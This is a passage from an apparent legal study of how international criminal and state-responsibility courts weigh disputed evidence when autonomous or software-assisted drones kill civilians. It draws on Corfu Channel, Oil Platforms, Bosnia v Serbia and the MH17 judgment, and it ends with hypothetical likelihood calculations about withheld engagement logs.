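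2. Two analysts separately locate the road. A bakery's security camera filmed the same van passing 40 seconds before the strike, so the court has a recording from somebody with no link to the channel.
3. A captured pilot from the unit recognizes the display. He explains that the box is green when the program has chosen the target and turns red when a pilot marks it.
4. The prosecutor applies for an arrest warrant. The clip, the location and the pilot's statement give reasonable grounds, even though somebody could have edited the color of the box.
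5. The army that captured the control station offers its memory in confidence. The prosecutor holds out for permission to disclose the contents. The full recording lasts nine minutes, and the box is green throughout, with no command from the pilot.
6. The prosecution must give the defense everything helpful to the accused. That includes recordings of 14 earlier flights in automatic mode, all of which hit army trucks.
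7. At the confirmation hearing, the judges find substantial grounds and send the case to trial.
8. The pilot testifies about the recording. An expert runs the program on 200 pictures of local vans, and it labels 58 of them as trucks. The defense gets the pictures and the program so that it can repeat the test.
9. The defense objects that the clip is an edited copy from an unknown source, and that an enemy army supplied the recording. The judges recognize both items as submitted and postpone the question of weight.

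The judges give the recording far more weight than the clip because it matches the bakery's footage to the second and the pilot explained it under cross-examination. They find that the drone killed two civilians, that it belonged to the commander's unit, and that software selected the van.

The judges then consider the commander, whom a technician had told in writing on April 20 that the program confused vans with trucks. The commander replied "noted" and left the order in place. The prosecution argues that ignoring the warning shows that he accepted civilian deaths. The defense points to the 14 flights that hit army trucks and says that he thought the technician was exaggerating. Both explanations are reasonable, so the judges cannot infer that he meant to attack civilians, and they acquit him. Under the Galić standard, they might well have convicted him. If he had replied "vans too, leave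 it on", the defense's explanation would no longer have been reasonable.

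## How courts judge states when evidence is missing or disputed

The commander in the white van case went free because nobody could prove what he was thinking. His state could still lose a case over the same attack. The judges would ask whether the attack was the state's act and whether it broke one of the state's obligations. They could often answer both questions without deciding which officer knew what. The difficulty is that the state would be the defendant, and it owns the records.

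### Why a state answers for its weapons

A state can act only through people, so international law defines whose conduct counts as the state's. Soldiers' conduct is the clearest example. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes a warring state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. In the Armed Activities case of 2005, which the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Uganda, the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' conduct even if they had disobeyed orders.

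In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) argues that an attack can be attributed to a state even if no soldier chose the target. However sophisticated the weapon, it is a tool, and the people who launch it carry out the attack. A court only has to establish that those people were acting for the state. It need not trace how the launch led to a civilian's death, because a legal rule, not a chain of physical causes, ties them to the state.

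Boutin, another legal scholar, disagrees about weapons that nobody can stop after launch. According to Gaeta, Boutin thinks some human conduct must have caused the breach. When an operator controls the weapon, can override it, or decides based on a program's recommendation, a court can find that conduct, though sometimes only in the leaders' decision to adopt the system. When nobody can intervene, Boutin considers the link between human conduct and the breach too weak. She would instead apply a rule written for people outside the government who carry out its instructions, and treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control.

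Gaeta replies that if the leaders' decision is enough when an operator had little real chance to intervene, it should also be enough when the operator had none. She adds that the UN lawyers who drafted the rules on state responsibility deliberately left causation out of them.

### Weapons that rewrite their own rules

The objection is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning. Pacholska (2022) wrote in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that no existing system could change its own rules beyond the framework people had set for it, and that many military experts thought such systems pure fantasy.

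Suppose an army launches a drone trained to attack rocket launchers. After a week of flights, the drone has learned that launchers often travel behind fuel tankers, and it starts attacking tankers. No soldier or programmer instructed it to do this, and the army's lawyers approved the drone before its behavior changed.

One of Pacholska's two replies is that the law places its duties on the people who decide on an attack. If a commander can't foresee whether the weapon will attack only lawful targets, launching it is already a breach, and the law attributes the commander's conduct to the state.

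Pacholska thinks this could be unfair, because the commander might be punished over a weapon that had passed its legal review and its tests in similar conditions. She therefore also proposes treating the weapon itself as an agent of the state. In 1949 the International Court of Justice described an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom it acts, and Pacholska would extend that idea to objects, though she acknowledges that nobody has used it this way. Her approach would make the state answerable without giving the machine any rights or moral standing.

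The reply about the commander seems enough to establish the state's responsibility, and it needs no new law. It is weakest if the commander had good reason to think the weapon could not change, perhaps because the manufacturer had not disclosed the learning feature. Even then, on Gaeta's argument, the attack is still the state's act. Whether the state broke a rule remains open.

### When a state's mistake might excuse it

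State responsibility does not, in principle, depend on anyone's state of mind, but particular rules can make it relevant. Lawyers disagree about whether a state that honestly and reasonably mistakes civilians for fighters has broken the rule against attacking civilians. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that it has not. She points to the claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which accepted in 2005 that Eritrean shelling might have destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had aimed at civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. Gaeta thinks that even a reasonable mistake does not excuse a breach of this rule.

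Pacholska's example shows why this matters for software. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach a military base carrying machetes for protection, and the base's automatic defense system marks them as a threat. In the first version, the commander asks human sentries to check, and he orders the system to fire after they confirm the threat. In the second version, the system fires without asking anyone. Pacholska argues that the state broke no rule in the first version if the commander could have done nothing more to check, but that it did break one in the second because nobody took an available precaution.

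The software makes the same error both times, and the outcome depends on what people did about it. In a case against a state, the machine's role therefore matters mainly as evidence of how carefully anyone checked the target.

A state might also claim that its weapon malfunctioned. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually accept a simple mechanical failure as a valid excuse, but may not accept a design flaw. A program that misreads a picture while running as its developers built it looks more like a design flaw. The state would also have to prove the malfunction, probably with logs it wants to keep secret.

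### Corfu Channel and what judges may infer

The International Court of Justice set out its approach to hidden evidence in its first judgment on the merits of a dispute, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found a newly laid minefield there.

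The judges never found out who had laid the minefield. Britain blamed two Yugoslav ships and accused Albania of colluding with them. Its main witness, a naval officer, had seen mines being loaded onto the ships in a Yugoslav port, but he had not seen anyone lay them. Britain also argued that Yugoslavia was the only neighboring country with mines of this type. The judges found no legal proof that Yugoslavia had any, and said that such a serious charge required more certainty.

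Britain's fallback argument was that Albania must at least have known. The judges held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew what happened there or shift the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps the victim from obtaining direct proof, they allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence," provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

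Two independent lines of evidence met that test:

- Albania watched the strait closely and had fired toward British cruisers that May. When Britain swept the mines, Albania protested to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the minefield. A government that had just learned of a secret minefield in its waters would be expected to object to it.
- The minelayers would have needed at least two hours, within about 500 meters of the shore for part of that time. Experts appointed by the Court sent a blacked-out motor ship past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night. Observers heard it at 1,800 meters and saw it at 570.

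The judges held Albania responsible for the explosions by 11 votes to 5, because it must have known of the mines and had not warned the ships.

In the same judgment, the Court did not penalize Britain for withholding evidence. Albania claimed that the British warships had come to intimidate it and to spy on its coastal defenses. The Court asked for the ships' orders, and Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The judges said they could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events themselves showed. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position and had not opened fire even after striking the mines.

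Britain had also swept the minefield without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The judges ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty, yet they relied on what the sweep found. They did not apply anything like the test for illegally obtained evidence that the International Criminal Court now uses under Article 69 of its statute.

### The missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*

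On October 16, 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later, calling this self-defense. When Iran sued, the International Court of Justice (2003) required the United States to prove that Iran had fired the missile. The American evidence had a gap at every point:

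| Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Fragments | They came from similar attacks earlier that year, not from this missile |
| Satellite images of launch sites in Iranian-held territory | Not clear enough to show working missile equipment |
| A Kuwaiti officer who watched the missile pass | He gave his statement ten years later and saw neither launch nor impact, and the Arabic version he signed omitted the missile's direction |
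| Shipping and defense publications that blamed Iran | Nobody could show where they got their information |
| A threat by Iran's president three months earlier | It could not show that Iran had carried out any particular later attack |

Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile. The United States had to prove that Iran had fired it, so the judges did not have to choose between the two countries. They found that the United States had not proved its claim.

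The Corfu approach did not help the United States, although Iran held the territory from which the missile was supposedly fired. A state's control of an area helps a victim only after other evidence shows that the event happened there, and the launch site was in dispute.

The judges also considered how the missile found its target. According to the American evidence, this type flew straight until it neared its objective, then locked onto something up to 12 degrees to either side of its course. The judges reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at that particular ship, only programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. That was one reason they did not consider the strike an armed attack on the United States, even if Iran had fired the missile. This reasoning concerned the right of self-defense. It would not help a state accused of harming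 civilians, because a state that launches a weapon without knowing which ship it will hit would struggle to rebut the charge that it failed to distinguish tankers from warships.

### Which reports judges believe

In the *Sea Isle City* ruling, the judges repeated a warning from an earlier case that widespread reports of a fact may all come from one source, and are then worth no more than that source. In the later Armed Activities case, they said they would be cautious with material that a party had prepared for the case or that came from a single source. They preferred accounts from the time of the events by people with direct knowledge, and gave particular attention to statements that went against the speaker's own side. The findings of a Ugandan judicial commission, which had cross-examined witnesses about looting by Ugandan soldiers, counted heavily against Uganda.

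In Congo's case against Uganda, the judges gave UN reports no fixed weight. They accepted that Ugandan troops had committed massive human rights violations because reports from several credible sources, many of them UN bodies, agreed on this. But when Congo tried to prove that Uganda controlled a rebel movement, the judges set aside passages from the UN Secretary-General's reports, along with press articles and a Human Rights Watch report. They found this material uncorroborated, second-hand or partisan, or found that it did not say what Congo claimed.

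By these tests, the UN panel's paragraph on the Kargu-2 in Libya would be weak evidence that a drone chose its own target, even though many articles repeated it. The concession by the head of US Central Command that the Minab strike correlated with an American missile would be strong evidence of who fired. Bloomberg's account of what Maven recommended came from unnamed people and would probably carry little weight without documents.

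### Bosnia's case and Serbia's blacked-out minutes

The standard of proof also rises with the seriousness of the charge. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the judges required fully conclusive evidence for the charge that Serbia had committed genocide. For the charge that it had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, they required somewhat less: a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. In 2007 they cleared Serbia of committing genocide but found that it had failed to prevent the one at Srebrenica.

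Bosnia had asked for the full minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, which Serbia had released only with passages blacked out. It argued that Serbia's refusal should shift the burden of proof to Serbia. The judges declined to order Serbia to produce the full text, noting that Bosnia already had extensive material, especially from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They noted Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions from the refusal, but did not state any. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented because he thought the refusal should have shifted the burden, or at least allowed the judges to rely more freely on inference.

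A government suing over a strike that may have involved software should therefore choose its claim according to the evidence it can get. Proving that a state deliberately used a machine to massacre civilians would require evidence of intent, which is probably in files the state has not released. A satellite image showing what was visible at the site may be almost enough to prove that the state failed to check its target.

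### Flight MH17 at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but applies that standard differently from a criminal court. Strong inferences that agree with one another can meet the standard, as can presumptions that the state has not rebutted.

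Courts can also shift the burden of proof to the state when the facts lie wholly or largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge. This approach grew out of cases about deaths and injuries in custody. If a healthy man dies in a police cell, the police can know what happened but his family can't, so the state has to provide a convincing explanation.

In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), 17 judges applied similar reasoning to the missile that destroyed Flight MH17, although they relied on inference and did not formally reverse the burden. Their argument ran as follows:

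1. Whoever fired the missile was either a member of the launcher's Russian crew or a separatist. Russia was responsible for both, so the judges did not need to decide which.
2. The Netherlands explained that the launcher, a Buk working without the rest of its system, could positively identify only its own side's aircraft. It labeled everything else a "foe", including airliners. Russia had never contested this, and the judges accepted it.
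3. Using such a launcher lawfully would have required some other way of checking the target, and only Russia knew whether anyone had checked. Russia had refused to help investigators identify the crew or to let them question the commander of the brigade that owned the launcher. It said there was too little evidence of Russian involvement, which the judges found implausible.
4. From the evidence and from Russia's silence, they inferred that nobody had taken any other step to verify the target. The launch was therefore an indiscriminate attack.

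The judges accepted that the crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They did not decide whether an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse a state, because no one had shown that this mistake was both honest and reasonable. They also held that Russia had failed in its separate duty to protect life. Russia could have closed its airspace near the border, warned airlines or involved air traffic controllers, but it did none of these.

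This may be the closest that an international court has come to ruling on a machine that labels targets. The launcher's limits were a fixed feature of its design, so the judges could determine how it would label an airliner without a recording of the radar screen from that day. A court could not rely on design alone for a program that the military updates every few weeks, or for a drone with both manual and automatic modes.

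The Court considered publicly available material as well as what the parties submitted. It gave significant weight to the factual findings of the UN commission on Ukraine, which later examined the Kherson drone videos. It was more cautious about the commission's legal conclusions, partly because the commission's job is to gather facts. On MH17, the judges relied mainly on the international police investigation and the Dutch criminal court. So by the time the videos and photographs posted by local people reached the Court, police and trial judges had tested them.

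Russia contested the case at the preliminary stage and then stopped taking part. Its last message, in March 2022, was a letter forwarding a video file, sent a few days after two pages that the judges called "bare assertions". The judges still had to be satisfied of the facts, so Russia's absence did not decide the case. According to the Court's press release, *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025), they spent considerable time making sure that Russia's absence did not prejudice it.

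The judges also treated Russia's lack of cooperation as a wrong in itself. They held that Russia had breached its duty to help the Court examine the case, and that its failure to investigate the attack properly and cooperate with the international investigators violated the victims' right to life. According to the press release, the relatives' suffering, which Russia's denials had prolonged, amounted to inhuman treatment.

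### One refused log in two courts

Suppose a drone hits a line of people outside a bakery and kills 12 of them. The attacking state admits the drone was its own but says an operator mistook the people for soldiers. It refuses to hand over the engagement log because the log would reveal how the drone finds targets.

The victims' government has satellite images that show a line outside the bakery every morning that week. It also has a captured drone of the same model, which has a manual and an automatic mode. In tests, the drone's program labeled civilians standing in line as soldiers in 31 of 100 pictures. Three newspapers, all citing the same unnamed officer, have reported that software chose the target.

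| Question | International Court of Justice | European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Whose drone was it? | The admission settles it | The admission settles it |
| Did anyone check the target properly? | The victims' government must prove that nobody did, but can rely on inference | The state has to support its account, and the judges can hold its silence against it |
| Did software select the target? | Not proved | Not proved, and the judges may not need to decide |
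| What follows from the refusal itself? | The Court formally notes it | Possibly a separate violation |

At the International Court of Justice, the judges could infer from the images that anyone looking carefully would have recognized a bakery line. But the state would only have to raise a reasonable doubt. A weather report showing thick fog that morning and evidence that soldiers had slept in the bakery the night before might defeat the inference. At the European Court of Human Rights, the state would also have to show what its operator did, because only the state has that information.

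The newspaper reports about the software count as one anonymous source. The captured drone proves what the model can do, and the tests show that its program makes this kind of mistake, but neither establishes which mode the crew used that morning. The state's refusal to release the log doesn't establish it either, because a state might hide the log whether it shows an automatic attack or a pilot who watched the line for a minute and then dived.

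The European judges could consider both possibilities, as they did with the two groups who might have fired at MH17. If the drone was in automatic mode, the state relied on a program that often mistakes civilians for soldiers, and the state has not shown that it had any other check. If a pilot chose the target, the state has not shown what made the mistake reasonable. Both possibilities lead to a violation, so the judges could rule against the state without deciding what role the machine played. The International Court of Justice could reason the same way, but it would want positive evidence for each possibility.

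Often neither court can hear the case. The International Court of Justice needs both states' consent. Iran sued over the oil platforms under a 1955 treaty with the United States, but that treaty ended in 2019, so Iran can't use it for the Minab strike. The European Court can't rule on Russian conduct after September 16, 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention, so it can't rule on the 2026 drone strike in Zaporizhzhia.

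### Why silence reveals more about who fired

Now suppose that the state had denied the bakery strike altogether. Other evidence, such as the type of drone and the direction it came from, makes it four times as likely that this state was responsible as that another was. The judges ask for its flight records for that morning, and it refuses. A guilty state would refuse perhaps 90% of the time. An innocent one also has secrets, but it has a strong motive to show where its drones really were, so suppose that it would refuse 30% of the time. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3:

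4/1 × 0.9/0.3 = 12/1, or about 92%

The state's silence about the software is worth much less. Suppose that the two modes are equally likely at the start. The log would expose the drone's sensors and target list in either mode, so the state would refuse about 90% of the time in both cases:

1/1 × 0.9/0.9 = 1/1, or 50%

These percentages are guesses, but the difference would remain with other reasonable figures, because an innocent state gains a lot by proving it did not fire, while a state that has admitted firing gains little by proving which mode it used.

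Judges also have more evidence to weigh alongside a state's refusal to hand over records when the question is who fired. There are usually only a few candidates, and fragments, radar tracks or intercepted calls may point to one of them. The question of what role a machine played has more possible answers, and for most of them only the attacker's files could confirm an inference.

Silence about the software is more informative when a state releases some logs and withholds others. If the state had published the logs of nine other strikes from that day, all showing a pilot marking the target, it could hardly argue that every log is too secret to release. Withholding only the bakery's log would suggest that this strike was different. Suppose the state would withhold that log 80% of the time if software had chosen the target and 40% of the time if a pilot had, since a recording of a pilot watching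 the line would also be damaging. The odds that software chose the target would rise from even to 2 to 1, or about 67%, which is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The judges could also offer to read the log in a closed session. A state that refuses even this weakens its claim that it is withholding the log only to keep secrets from its enemies.

A court that never learns what the software did can still order the state to compensate the families. But it would have little basis for ordering the state to correct the program or to stop using the automatic mode near towns, because it could not say that the program or the mode had caused the deaths.
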